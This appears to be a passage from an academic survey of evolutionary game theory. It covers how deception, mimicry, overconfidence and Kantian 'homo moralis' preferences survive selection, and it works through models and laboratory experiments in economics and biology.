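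Ed Hopkins's *Competitive Altruism, Mentalizing, and Signaling* (2014) treats altruistic acts as the costly sign, which altruists use to attract better partners. The sign is especially valuable to altruists who can also understand other people's states of mind. An altruist minds the cost of a gift less than a selfish agent does, because it values what the recipient gains. That could explain why only altruists make large gifts. But the whole material cost still reduces the altruist's fitness. A gift would have to cost more than 0.6 to deter exploiters in a single trust deal, and the altruist would get back only 0.4.

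Gifts make more sense at the start of a long relationship. If partners return after a fair deal and leave after being cheated, three deals are worth 1.2 to an honest agent and 0.6 to an exploiter who cheats at once, so a gift that costs 1 is worthwhile only for the honest agent. But an exploiter who waits until the third deal to cheat would gain 1.4, and so would give the gift too. Expensive signs of commitment therefore keep out impatient impostors better than patient ones.

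### How long before the mimics arrive?

The results could still hold for the medium run if convincing mimicry evolves more slowly than preferences do. That depends on how long the first good mimic takes to appear, because mimics spread fast once they exist. Suppose nearly everyone in the prisoner's dilemma above is a handshaker, one agent in a million is a mimic, and payoffs are numbers of offspring. Mimics then leave four offspring for every three that handshakers leave, and the ratio grows as mimics become more common. They reach half the population in fewer than fifty generations.

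The first good mimic of an inherited facial expression may take a very long time to appear, because it must show the expression without the behaviour that usually goes with it. When people learn from one another, someone can copy a sign as soon as they notice that it is profitable. The medium run is therefore likely to be much shorter for traits that spread by imitation.

### Letting deception evolve

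In *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin account for the resources that faking requires. An agent inherits both a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication, and each level above the lowest reduces its material payoff further. For example, brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and learning to deceive people takes time that could be spent learning something else.

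When agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one deceives the other with some probability. A successful deceiver sees its victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then chooses the action it likes best given that false belief. If the deception fails, or if both agents have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

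Heller and Mohlin call an outcome efficient if it gives the two players the highest combined material payoff. They found that, except in games where different outcomes yield equal payoffs, every stable population plays the efficient outcome in every encounter, even if deception lowers the deceiver's payoff only slightly and almost always succeeds. The reason is again the secret handshake, but here the newcomers are as sophisticated as the incumbents they copy.

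A stable population of this kind contains no deceivers. Everybody takes the same action, so sophistication brings nothing, and agents who save its cost replace those who pay it. But the population must also be able to withstand deceivers who arrive later. Let $g$ be the most that an agent can gain by departing from the efficient outcome while the other player sticks to it. Let $k_n$ be the cost of level $n$ and $q_n$ the probability that it deceives an agent of the lowest level. A rare deceiver gains $q_n g$ on average and pays $k_n$, so the efficient outcome is stable only if

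$$g\;\le\;\min_{n\ge 2}\frac{k_n}{q_n}.$$

The right-hand side is the lowest cost per successful deception. The condition is also sufficient if the game has a punishment action, which keeps the other player below the efficient payoff whatever that player does. Incumbents use this action against cheats they recognise.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 3, so $g$ is 1, and defection serves as the punishment. Suppose level 2 lowers an agent's payoff by 0.3 and deceives a quarter of the time. The reduction averages 1.2 per successful deception, which is more than $g$, so a level-2 newcomer earns 2.95, less than the 3 that incumbents get. If level 3 lowers the payoff by 0.6 but deceives three times out of four, the reduction is only 0.8 per success. A level-3 newcomer then earns 3.15, and cooperation is not stable. If defecting against a cooperator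 yielded 3.5, newcomers at both levels would earn less than 3, and cooperation would be stable against them.

The temptation is even smaller in the trust game. An exploiter gains 0.2, but only in the half of its encounters in which it moves second, so $g$ is 0.1. Rewarded trust is therefore stable whenever each successful deception subtracts at least 0.1 from the deceiver's payoff. In the coordination game, $g$ is zero at the efficient outcome, which is stable however small that deduction is.

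If deception lowers an agent's payoff by less than defecting against a cooperator raises it, a prisoner's dilemma has no stable population. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would cycle endlessly between periods when nearly everyone is naive and cooperative and periods when agents of several cognitive levels coexist and play inefficiently. If deception does not lower payoffs, only outcomes from which no agent gains by deviating can be stable. This supports Samuelson's objection in the case he had in mind, where a mimic needs no special ability.

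Deceivers can persist in zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that level-2 sophistication lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and lets it always deceive level 1, and that any higher level lowers the payoff too much to be worthwhile. A level-2 agent wins 1 from every level-1 agent it meets, and agents of equal level break even on average. If a tenth of the population has level 1, these agents lose to everyone else and average −0.9. The other nine-tenths win 0.1 on average, but subtracting 1 for their sophistication leaves them at −0.9 too. This mixture is stable, although everyone would average zero if nobody could deceive.

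The model favours deceivers by assuming that victims never become suspicious, no matter how many people have used similar stories to fool others. Heller and Mohlin expect their stable populations to survive if deception is less powerful. The model also works against deceivers by assuming that agents of the same level always read each other correctly. If they read each other only some of the time, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable no matter how much deception costs, just as it was without deceivers. Outcomes that are both efficient and Nash equilibria remain stable.

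Agents in the main model care only about what the players do. If they can also care about which type they are facing, a population may stay sophisticated because sophisticated agents are hard to fool. Almost any outcome can then be stable, as long as agents give up little payoff to be sophisticated and would have to give up a lot to deceive a sophisticated agent.

### Can people tell who will cooperate?

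Nobody has measured $k_n$ or $q_n$ directly, but experiments show how well people predict each other's behaviour. For *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk in groups of three for half an hour. Each participant then played a prisoner's dilemma in private with each of the other two and predicted their choices. The players cooperated 73.7 per cent of the time, so random predictions of defection would have been right in 26.3 per cent of cases. The players' predictions of defection were right in 56.8 per cent of cases, and their predictions of cooperation in 80.7 per cent.

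These figures imply that players expected cooperation from about 89 per cent of those who went on to cooperate, but also from about 60 per cent of those who went on to defect. Suppose first movers in the trust game decided whom to trust with the same accuracy. Honest second movers and exploiters would then both average about 0.76. If rewarded trust yielded 0.9 instead of 0.8, honest second movers would average 0.85 and do better than exploiters, but if it yielded 0.7, they would average 0.67 and do worse. This much accuracy can therefore sustain a conscience only in exchanges where rewarded trust yields enough.

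The experiment may also overstate how visible a lasting disposition is. Players chose separately for each partner, so a correct prediction could reflect how well the pair had got on that afternoon.

Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven found weaker detection in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012). Subjects watched television contestants who faced a prisoner's dilemma for prize money, and estimated each contestant's chance of cooperating, before and after the contestants talked. Estimates were only 7 percentage points higher for cooperators than for defectors. If first movers trusted 57 per cent of honest agents and 50 per cent of exploiters, the average payoff in the trust game would be 0.63 for honest agents and 0.70 for exploiters.

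The observers could not question the contestants, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier result. They did correctly expect more cooperation from contestants who volunteered a promise. Anyone can easily make a promise, so if the mimicry argument is right, promises should long ago have stopped being a sign of cooperation.

People can also judge a partner by past behaviour, and a record of cooperation is harder to fake than a sincere face because acquiring one requires cooperating. Heller and Mohlin (2015) studied agents who see a little of a partner's past behaviour before playing a prisoner's dilemma. A good record may help to preserve cooperation, but whether cooperation is stable in their model depends on the payoffs, and a population in which everybody defects is stable however much agents can observe.

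### Commitment and morality

*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and Van Veelen, 2021) argues that Frank's idea explains far more of human morality than most researchers allow. Researchers have mostly studied why people cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. They usually explain it by population structure, which often amounts to helping relatives, or by repeated dealings with the same people. Choice of partners is a much less common explanation. Akdeniz and Van Veelen would rather ask why people act against their material interest in games where one player moves after the other, such as the ultimatum game and the trust game. Commitment can explain that without relatives or repetition, and it accounts for anger and vengefulness as well as honesty.

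Rejected offers in the ultimatum game are the strongest evidence for the commitment explanation. A rejection leaves both players poorer, so neither self-interest nor a general concern for others can explain it between strangers who will never meet again, but commitment can. Commitment explains help that nobody sees less well, unless the helper's disposition is visible on other occasions. It is also the explanation most vulnerable to mimics, because it depends on people being able to read each other's character, whereas help for relatives can evolve without that ability.

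Akdeniz and Van Veelen argue that group structure and repeated interaction cannot fully explain human moral sentiments, because some animals live in similarly structured groups and meet the same partners as often, yet have not evolved similar sentiments. An explanation based on commitment must also account for this difference between humans and other animals. One possible reason is that few animals can work out how another would react to a theft that has not happened yet. Among animals that cannot, a taste for revenge would deter only those that had already suffered revenge.

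## When does selection favour overconfidence?

An overconfident agent wants the highest material payoff but misjudges how to get it. The word covers several mistakes, which Wang, Friedman and Bowen distinguish in *Overconfidence and Market Performance*. Overestimation means thinking one's own performance is better than it is. Overplacement means ranking oneself too high among others. Overprecision means trusting one's information more than it deserves. A shopkeeper who expects to earn 15 next month when 12 is realistic overestimates her prospects. If she expects 12 but feels certain of earning between 11 and 13, when she could easily earn anything from 6 to 18, she is overprecise.

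These mistakes need not occur in the same people. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, overprecision did not go together with overrating one's rank in profits. Models of firms and fights mostly use overestimation, while those of financial markets mostly use overprecision. The choice matters because in some markets one of these two mistakes raises an agent's payoff and the other lowers it.

### A firm that overrates its market

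In the duopoly where the price is 12 minus total output, a firm that believes the 12 is 15 produces as much as one that values each sale at an extra 3. If its rival knows both the true demand and what the firm believes, the rival cuts its output as before, and the optimist earns 18 instead of the 16 a realist would earn. This is still less than the optimist expected, which was a profit of 36 at a price of 6.

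Heifetz and colleagues interpret their evolving duopoly this way, as a population of firms that misjudge demand. This interpretation makes a difference only when firms choose prices rather than quantities. A taste for selling made a firm cut its price, but optimism about demand makes it raise its price, and its rival then does the same. In the earlier price-setting market, each firm sells 4 units plus the amount by which the other's price exceeds its own. A firm that believes the 4 is a 7 earns a profit of 18 against a realist, so optimism raises profit whether firms choose prices or quantities.

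Selection also favours overconfidence when each firm's output helps the other. Suppose each unit that one firm produces raises the other's price by a half. By the formula of Heifetz and colleagues, selection then settles on firms that believe demand is 13.1 when it is really 12, and each earns 66.6 instead of the 64 that two realists would. If each unit instead lowers the other's price by a half, selection settles on a belief of 12.6, and each firm earns 22.3, less than the 23.0 that two realists would.

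Overrating one's ability can also make an agent less aggressive. *Overconfidence and risk taking* (2025) describes a tournament in which output is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and players overestimate what their ability adds. A player who thinks he is far ahead has less reason to work hard, because extra effort seems unlikely to change who wins. Rivals respond to what the mistaken belief makes the agent do, so overconfidence does not always make them back down.

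### Two traders with the same news

*Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (Kyle and Wang, 1997) applies the argument to financial markets. In its model, two informed traders speculate in the same asset, and one of them may overrate the precision of its information. A simplified version with a single report reuses the duopoly's numbers.

Suppose both traders receive a report that a share is worth 24 more than its market price. The errors in such reports have the same variance as the share's true value, so a trader who weighs the report correctly gives it a weight of one-half and expects the share to be worth 12 more. An overconfident trader believes that the variance of the errors is 60 per cent of its actual size, so it gives the report a weight of $1/(1+0.6)$, or five-eighths, and expects the share to be worth 15 more.

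If each share the two traders buy raises the price by 1, a trader's average profit per share is 12 minus their combined purchases, which is the duopoly's price formula. The overconfident trader buys 6 shares. The accurate trader knows that this will greatly reduce the profit on each share, so it buys only 3. The overconfident trader earns 18 and the accurate one earns 9, whereas two accurate traders would have earned 16 each.

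When the report is equally bad, the overconfident trader expects the share to be worth 15 less and sells 6, with the same result. An optimist that adds 3 to every estimate does worse. It earns 18 on good news, but on bad news it sells too little, its rival sells more, and it earns only 10. If good and bad news are equally likely, the optimist averages 14, which is less than it would earn with accurate beliefs.

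Average profits to the trader in the row are as follows:

| Own belief | Rival is accurate | Rival is overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 16 | 9 |
| Overconfident | 18 | 10 |

Kyle and Wang found that their model produces a prisoner's dilemma for some parameter values. A trader earns more by being overconfident, whether the rival is overconfident or accurate, but two overconfident traders earn less than two accurate ones. If two funds choose their managers in this situation, both hire overconfident ones.

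The table holds the price response fixed. In Albert Kyle's 1985 model, on which the two-trader model builds, competitive market makers set that response. They know that an overconfident trader's orders exaggerate the news, so they move the price less for each share. With this change to the example, a lone overconfident trader earns 22 per cent more than an accurate one would, and its rival earns 39 per cent less than it otherwise would. When both are overconfident, each earns 21 per cent less than if both were accurate, so the dilemma remains.

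The advantage disappears if the trader is too overconfident. With the price response fixed, a trader who expects more than 18 does worse than an accurate one. A trader who took the report at face value would expect 24 and buy 12 shares. Its rival would stay out of the market, but the trader would still earn nothing.

Benos (1998) studied extreme overprecision among risk-neutral traders and also found that they may earn more than they would with accurate beliefs. Aviad Heifetz and Yossi Spiegel made a similar case for mild optimism before their joint work with Chris Shannon. In all these models, the mistaken agent gains because others recognise the mistake and adjust to it.

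How others adjust depends on what they know and whether they also make mistakes. In *On the Impacts of Overconfidence under Information Diversity*, two groups of traders follow unrelated kinds of news. When one group becomes more overconfident, it trades more aggressively, and the market can become more liquid, so orders move prices less. The other group then has a reason to trade more, whereas the accurate trader in the example above traded less. *Irrational Financial Markets* (Rousseau, Germain and Vahnems, 2007) obtains the same results as Kyle and Wang as long as market makers are rational. When market makers have mistaken beliefs too, moderately underconfident traders can do better than rational ones. The published version, *Irrational Market Makers* (Germain, Rousseau and Vanhems, 2014), repeats this finding.

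### Overconfidence that nobody sees

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011) presents a model in which rivals need not know that an agent is overconfident. Two agents can each claim a resource worth $r$. If only one claims it, that agent gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses $c$, and the stronger one gets the resource. Neither agent knows for certain which is stronger, and each claims the resource if it believes it is the stronger one. An overconfident agent overestimates its own strength and so claims more often.

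In a simplified version, each agent forms an impression of which of them is stronger. Each impression is right with probability $a$, independently of the other. An unbiased agent claims only if its impression is favourable. An overconfident agent always believes it is stronger, so it also claims when its impression is unfavourable. Whether overconfidence spreads depends on these extra claims.

Suppose an overconfident agent with an unfavourable impression meets an unbiased agent. With probability $1-a$ the impression is wrong and the overconfident agent is really the stronger one. It then gets the resource, and has to fight for it only if the other has also misjudged the situation. With probability $a$ it is the weaker one. It then gets the resource only if its stronger opponent mistakenly backs down, and otherwise it pays for a lost fight. On average the extra claim brings

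$$(1-a)\big[r-(1-a)c\big]+a\big[(1-a)r-ac\big]=(1-a^2)\,r-\big[a^2+(1-a)^2\big]c,$$

so overconfident agents can invade an unbiased population if

$$\frac{r}{c}>\frac{a^2+(1-a)^2}{1-a^2}.$$

If impressions of an opponent's strength are no better than chance, selection favours overconfidence only when the prize is worth more than two-thirds of the cost of a fight. The threshold rises to 1.9 times the cost if impressions are right 80 per cent of the time, and to 9.3 times if they are right 95 per cent of the time. Uncertainty about strength helps overconfidence because it makes stronger opponents back down by mistake.

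The condition becomes stricter as overconfidence spreads, because fewer opponents back down. If $a=0.8$ and the prize is worth three times the cost, overconfident agents grow from a small minority to half the population and stop there, because the extra claims then bring nothing on average. With $c=1$, every agent's average payoff is then 0.9, down from 1.1 when all agents were unbiased. At the same $a$, overconfident agents take over entirely only if the prize is worth more than five times the cost. If it is worth less than 0.38 times the cost, even claims that follow a favourable impression lose on average, and timid agents who never claim can invade. In the full model, Johnson and Fowler likewise found that populations tend to become overconfident when the prize is large enough relative to the cost, and that unbiased agents are stable only under limited conditions.

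James Marshall and colleagues (2013) replied in *On Evolutionary Explanations of Cognitive Biases* that a bias in behaviour is different from a bias in belief. The agents in the model follow a poor rule, because they claim the resource if they think they would win, whatever the prize and the cost. With $a=0.8$ and a prize of 3, an agent with an unfavourable impression correctly believes that it has a one in five chance of being stronger. Among unbiased agents, a claim would still bring it 0.4 on average, so it would claim if it also considered the chance of meeting no resistance. An agent with accurate beliefs that weighs costs and benefits properly therefore does at least as well as an overconfident one, and overconfidence helps in this model only by making up for the poor rule.

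The reply fits the earlier result that no hidden type can earn more than a payoff maximiser, but it does not show that overconfidence failed to evolve in this way. Selection can only act on the variations that arise, and an inflated sense of one's strength may be easier to produce than a rule that weighs prizes, costs and probabilities. That is a claim about how brains make decisions, so it needs evidence from outside the model.

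*On the Survival of Overconfident Traders in a Competitive Securities Market* (Hirshleifer and Luo, 2000) presents a financial model with the same structure. Rational and overconfident traders compete in a market where each is too small to affect the price, so being seen as overconfident brings no advantage. Other people trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value and push its price away from what the information justifies. Traders dislike risk, so they exploit this mispricing cautiously. The overconfident ones underestimate the risk and overreact to their information, so they take larger positions and can earn higher profits.

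Let $V$ be the true variance of the errors in the traders' information and $V_c$ the smaller variance in which overconfident traders believe. Hirshleifer and Luo found that the overconfident share of informed traders settles at

$$\frac{K\,V_c}{V-V_c},$$

or at 100 per cent if the formula gives more than 1. Here $K$ increases with traders' dislike of risk, with the volatility of the asset and with the amount of uninformed trading. Suppose $V=1$ and $K=0.5$. If overconfident traders put the variance at 0.6, like the trader in the earlier example, they end up as three-quarters of the informed traders. If they put it at 0.2, their share is only an eighth, because they push prices so far that rational traders profit from betting against them. If they put it at two-thirds or more, they drive out the rational traders completely.

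Overconfidence here offsets the traders' dislike of risk. Selection in the model rewards expected profit, and the rational traders give up some of it for safety. A trader with accurate beliefs who minded risk less could take equally large positions and would choose their direction better. The result also depends on what selection rewards. Hirshleifer and Luo point out that overconfident traders have higher expected profits but lower expected utility, since they take more risk than they realise. If a few large losses can put a trader out of business, higher average profits may not be enough for survival.

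### Convincing others by convincing oneself

Someone who feigns confidence has to keep their doubts out of their face and voice. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people solve this problem by deceiving themselves first, so that they have no doubts to hide. Self-deceivers gain only if others take their confidence as evidence that they are right. With commitment, by contrast, the optimistic firm gains because its rival knows that the firm is wrong about demand.

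*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) reports two experiments that tested the idea, with 688 participants in total. Participants first worked on a difficult cognitive task. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, in a short face-to-face conversation, that they had done better than the rest. Participants also reported how well they thought they had done, but in private, so these reports were not part of the attempt to persuade. Those who expected to have to persuade somebody were significantly more overconfident than the control group.

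To test whether confidence makes people more persuasive, the experimenters gave participants noisy feedback on their performance. By chance, some participants received better feedback than their performance warranted, which raised their confidence for reasons unrelated to their ability. These participants were more persuasive in the conversations that followed. Without the random feedback, confident people might have been more persuasive only because they were more able.

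The two findings support both steps of Trivers's argument, that an opportunity to persuade raises confidence and that confidence persuades. They do not establish that the benefit outweighs the harm, because participants did not have to live with the consequences of an inflated view of themselves, such as taking on a job they could not do. The effect on beliefs appeared within one session, which shows that people adjust their confidence to the occasion. This could come from selection for a capacity to deceive oneself, or from a habit people learn because it works.

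The benefit of overconfidence may shrink when everyone is overconfident. If an evaluator knows that applicants typically overrate themselves by ten points, she can subtract ten points from each applicant's apparent self-assessment. An applicant who overrates herself by the usual amount then gains no advantage over the others, but one who judges herself accurately will seem worse than she is. Overconfidence can therefore persist even though evaluators are not deceived on average.

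### Mistaken beliefs about the other player

Agents can also misjudge what others will do. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, gave each player in a two-player game a rule that turns the opponent's actual strategy into a possibly mistaken belief about it. Each player chooses the best reply to its belief. The biases are in equilibrium if neither player could raise its material payoff by having a different bias, given the other's bias and the change in play that would result.

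If firms in the price-setting market can misjudge each other's price only by a fixed amount, then in equilibrium both charge 8 and believe the other charges 12. In the quantity-setting market, each firm produces 4.8 units and believes the other produces 2.4. Both errors are wishful thinking, since a higher price or a lower output from the rival would benefit the firm. Profits in each market are the same as when the firms' objectives evolved.

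In the hawk and dove game, wishful thinking can be self-fulfilling. An agent convinced that everyone will give way behaves just like the fighter, so its opponents do give way unless they share its conviction.

Biases of this kind cannot produce cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because a payoff maximiser defects even if it has far too high an opinion of its partner. To cooperate, an agent needs a different preference or a mistaken belief about the payoffs themselves.

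### Why doesn't experience correct the mistake?

Experience should correct these beliefs. The firm that charges 8 and thinks its rival charges 12 expects to sell 8 units but sells only 4. Whether its mistake lasts, and whether it still brings an advantage, depends on how the firm explains the shortfall.

Suppose that, in the quantity duopoly, the firm that believes demand is 15 sees only the price, not its rival's output. When the price is 3 lower than expected, the firm can keep its belief by concluding that its rival produces 3 units more than it really does. Because a firm produces less when it expects more output from its rival, the two mistakes cancel exactly, and both firms end up producing 4 units and earning 16. The firm still believes that demand is 15, and now also believes that its rival produces 7 units, but its optimism no longer affects the outcome.

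Another mistake can persist and still affect the firm's behaviour. Suppose each extra unit lowers the price by 1, but a firm believes that it lowers the price by only a half. The firm sees its rival's output and adjusts the rest of its demand estimate to fit the prices it observes, until it believes that the price is 7.5 minus half of total output. It produces 6 units, the rival responds with 3, and the price is 3, as the firm expected. The firm earns 18 and would discover its mistake only by trying a different output.

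Selection on this mistake has no natural stopping point. If the two firms believe that a unit lowers the price by $1/u_1$ and $1/u_2$, firm 1 earns

$$\pi_1=\frac{144\,u_1}{(1+u_1+u_2)^2},$$

which is highest when $u_1=1+u_2$. A firm therefore always does best if it is somewhat more mistaken than its rival. When both believe in a half, each earns 11.52, but a firm that believed in a third would earn 12. The population moves towards the most extreme version available, and the closer firms come to thinking that their output does not affect the price at all, the closer their profits come to zero.

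Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober study such beliefs more generally in *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, first circulated in 2020. Their agents start from different and possibly wrong models of a game and estimate the rest from experience. They found that this learning can give an advantage to biases that would otherwise harm the agents who have them.

Hirshleifer and Luo report psychological evidence that people credit themselves with their successes and blame outside factors for their failures. Someone who learns this way can remain overconfident even while losing money, so the persistence of overconfidence is weak evidence that it brings any advantage.

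### When overconfidence loses

When nobody else reacts, an accurate belief is at least as good as a mistaken one for an agent that uses it well. Optimism lowers a monopolist's profit, just as a taste for selling did. The same holds for someone deciding whether to cross a river or start a business in a market without close rivals. Heifetz and colleagues report that Alvaro Sandroni reached a comparable result for competitive markets. In his model, agents who predict accurately drive out those who do not, and the market's expectations converge to correct ones.

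Optimism also disappears if rivals cannot detect it. Heifetz and colleagues worked out how much of it survives when firms see each other's beliefs only in some encounters. In the duopoly with identical products, if firms see them with probability $p$, their formula gives a surviving overestimate of

$$\frac{24p}{9+p}.$$

Firms believe that demand is 14.4 at $p=1$, 13.3 at $p=0.5$ and 12.3 at $p=0.1$, and they estimate it correctly at $p=0$. This mechanism should therefore produce very little overconfidence in markets where people trade anonymously.

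Small investors are a likely case of overconfidence without any such compensation, since they seldom know or influence the people they trade with. Among some 66,000 households with accounts at an American discount broker between 1991 and 1996, those that traded most earned 11.4 per cent a year, while the market returned 17.9 per cent. Daniel and Hirshleifer (2016), in *Overconfident Investors, Predictable Returns, and Excessive Trading*, regard aggressive trading with high risk and low net returns as a sign of overconfidence among professional asset managers as well as individuals. Yet Oberlechner and Osler (2012), in *Survival of Overconfidence in Currency Markets*, found that trading losses do not drive overconfident currency dealers out of the market. Their result counts against the claim that markets remove mistaken traders, but we cannot tell from it which of the routes, if any, keeps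 these dealers in business.

Researchers can measure overprecision directly in laboratory markets. Wang and colleagues had participants trade an asset that paid either 300 or 100. Each trader first saw a few balls drawn from a bag. Depending on the bag, a ball's colour indicated the correct payment 60 or 80 per cent of the time. For example, two black balls from the less reliable bag implied a 69 per cent chance of the high payment, so a trader who reported 80 per cent was overconfident by 11 percentage points.

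Among experienced traders, overconfidence raised profits in some of the markets where everyone knew how reliable the others' information was. It lowered profits where traders knew only the reliability of their own information, which Wang and colleagues consider the most realistic setting. A trader in that setting cannot tell whether the other party knows more, so doubt is more valuable. Wang and colleagues also found no systematic effect of trading on how overconfident people were.

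## Does it matter who meets whom, and in how large a population?

Alger and Weibull conclude in their survey of the field that when agents cannot see one another's preferences, selection favours payoff maximisers only if the population is large and agents meet at random. Even without this information, agents who often meet their own type can do better by being generous, and agents who compete with only a few others can do better by being spiteful.

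### Gifts among one's own kind

Suppose agents meet in pairs, and each can give the other a gift that lowers the giver's payoff by $c$ and raises the receiver's by $b$. A payoff maximiser never gives. If matching is random, a rare giver loses $c$ in every encounter and almost never meets another giver, so givers die out however large $b$ is.

Under assortative matching, agents meet their own type more often than chance would bring about. Let a rare giver meet another giver with probability $k$. It always pays $c$ and receives $b$ in a share $k$ of its encounters, so it averages $kb-c$. Everyone else averages almost exactly zero. Givers therefore spread if

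$$kb>c.$$

The biologist William Hamilton derived this condition for relatives in 1964. A giver doesn't need to recognise relatives or other givers, because the pattern of encounters already ensures that they receive enough of its gifts.

With $c=1$ and $b=3$, the gift game is the prisoner's dilemma from earlier sections with one unit subtracted from every payoff. In that game, cooperation among randomly matched agents was stable only if they could always see each other's preferences. With $k$ above one third, cooperation is stable even if agents can never see each other's preferences.

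The size of $k$ depends on how traits spread. If each child copies one parent or the other with equal probability, the sibling of a child with a rare trait has the same trait half the time, so $k=\tfrac12$. If children copy a parent only 80 per cent of the time and otherwise copy a random adult, $k$ falls to $0.8\times0.8\times\tfrac12=0.32$, just too low for the gifts above. People also tend to meet others from the same area, school or religion, which raises $k$ for traits they learn there.

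### What the surviving agents maximise

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, extended this reasoning from gifts to a very broad class of games. With $\pi(x,y)$ as the material payoff from playing $x$ against $y$, they found that selection favours agents who maximise

$$u(x,y)=(1-k)\,\pi(x,y)+k\,\pi(x,x).$$

The first part is the agent's own payoff, given what the other player does. The second is the payoff the agent would get if the other player acted the same way as the agent. Alger and Weibull call such an agent *homo moralis*, because the second part resembles Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. In the gift game, giving lowers the first part by $(1-k)c$ and raises the second by $k(b-c)$. The net change is $kb-c$, so the agent gives exactly when Hamilton's condition holds.

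The weight equals $k$ because of what happens to newcomers. When nearly everyone plays $x$, rare newcomers who play $z$ meet incumbents with probability $1-k$ and each other with probability $k$. They average

$$(1-k)\,\pi(z,x)+k\,\pi(z,z),$$

which is the value that *homo moralis* puts on playing $z$. Incumbents of this type have already chosen the action that makes this expression as large as possible, so newcomers cannot find a better one.

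An altruist who gives the other player's payoff a weight of $k$ would make the same gifts as *homo moralis*, but the two types behave differently in other games. In the earlier coordination game, two players got 6 each if both chose A and 2 each if both chose B. A player who chose A against B got 0, and the other got 5. Suppose $k=\tfrac12$ and everyone plays B. For an altruist, switching to A is worth half of 5, or 2.5, and staying with B is worth 2 plus half of 2, or 3, so it stays. For *homo moralis*, A is worth half of 6, or 3, and B is worth 2, so it switches. Rare newcomers who always play A also average 3, since half their partners are newcomers too, and they displace the altruists, who earn 2. Alger argues more generally that this kind of morality is stable in games where altruism may fail.

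*Homo moralis* can also strictly prefer to randomise. In the earlier chore game, everyone would get nothing if everyone always worked or if everyone always rested. An agent with $k=\tfrac12$ therefore prefers resting with probability 7/12 to any other plan. Its average payoff is 0.97, compared with 0.75 for payoff maximisers, who rest three-quarters of the time. Alger and Weibull point out that such preferences generally violate the standard axioms of expected utility.

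The theorem applies to pairs who play a symmetric game in an infinite population. Payoffs and preferences must vary continuously with actions, and agents must be able to choose from a continuous range of actions or probabilities. Agents know how likely they are to meet each type, but not which type they have met, and they play an equilibrium given that knowledge. They cannot influence whom they meet. Under these conditions, *homo moralis* with weight $k$ is stable against every type that would behave differently. Like the earlier stability results, the theorem identifies the behaviour that survives more precisely than the motive behind it.

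Under random matching, $k$ is zero, so the moral part disappears and the surviving agent is the payoff maximiser. Payoff maximisers are also stable at any $k$ if nobody's payoff depends on what others do, because the best action for one agent is then the best for all. But if payoffs do depend on others' actions and $k is even slightly positive, Alger and Weibull found that payoff maximisers are typically unstable.

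When relatives know each other's preferences, as they often do, the commitment effect also operates. Alger reports that in games where agents differ in how much weight they put on the other's payoff, the stable weight lies above $k$ if more effort by one agent encourages the other to do more, and below $k$ if it discourages the other. She suggests that families may therefore have evolved to be more generous where people lived by hunting whales together than where they farmed. This could be tested, though whale hunters differ from farmers in many other ways.

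### Looking for the moral motive in the laboratory

Researchers can test for this motive with games in which it leads to different choices from selfishness, altruism or a dislike of inequality. In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners’ dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) had 96 students in Zürich play a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first and the other responded. Before learning their role, the students chose a first move and a response to each possible first move. They also estimated how often others would cooperate, and earned more money for more accurate estimates.

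Given each student's own estimates, Miettinen and colleagues worked out how much of the observed behaviour six theories could account for:

| What people are assumed to care about | Free parameters | Behaviour it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 0 | 28% |
| Own payoff and the other's (altruism) | 1 | 44% |
| Own payoff and inequality | 2 | 60% |
| Own payoff and the other's, depending on who is ahead | 2 | 82% |
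| The same, with rewards and punishments for the other's conduct | 3 | 83% |
| Own payoff and what would happen if both acted alike (*homo moralis*) | 1 | 83% |

*Homo moralis* fits as much of the behaviour as any other theory with only one free parameter, but a theory can fit a lot of behaviour simply because it rules out very little. Miettinen and colleagues ran eight comparisons, using methods that correct for this or for the number of parameters. The two theories in which concern for the other depends on who is ahead were among the best, although *homo moralis* or the inequality theory beat them in some comparisons. Each student made only three choices, all in one game, so the data could hardly establish which theory is best.

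Asking for the estimates mattered because people tend to expect others to act as they do. Students who returned cooperation expected 67 per cent of others to do the same, while those who always defected expected 35 per cent. The true figure was 47 per cent. A selfish first mover who is too optimistic about others may cooperate just as a moral one would, so researchers can tell the two apart only if they know what each believes.

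van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, collected much more data from each person. Their 136 subjects in Tilburg played 18 games: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games, in both roles. In one of the trust games, both players get 30 points if the first mover doesn't trust the second. If the first mover does, the second can keep most of the money, leaving the first with 10 and taking 90, or can share it so that both get 50. Another game is the same except that sharing gives both players 70.

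A first mover who expects the other player to keep the money does not expect to receive the amount from sharing. That amount should therefore not affect her first move if she cares only about her own payoff or about how payoffs compare. But if she has the moral motive and would share as second mover, the amount matters, because she also considers how well she would do against someone like herself. Leaving other motives aside, she trusts if her moral weight is at least one third in the game where sharing gives 50, or at least one fifth in the game where it gives 70. A subject with a weight of 0.25 would therefore trust only in the second game.

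Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated each subject's moral weight together with their dislike of being behind and of being ahead. After they excluded 24 subjects with implausibly large estimates, the remaining 112 had a median moral weight of 0.10 and a mean of 0.13, and individual estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.72. When they sorted the subjects into two or three types, every type had some moral concern, combined with a dislike of being behind, of being ahead, or of both. Allowing for reciprocity hardly changed the estimated moral weights, and the model fit noticeably worse without the moral motive.

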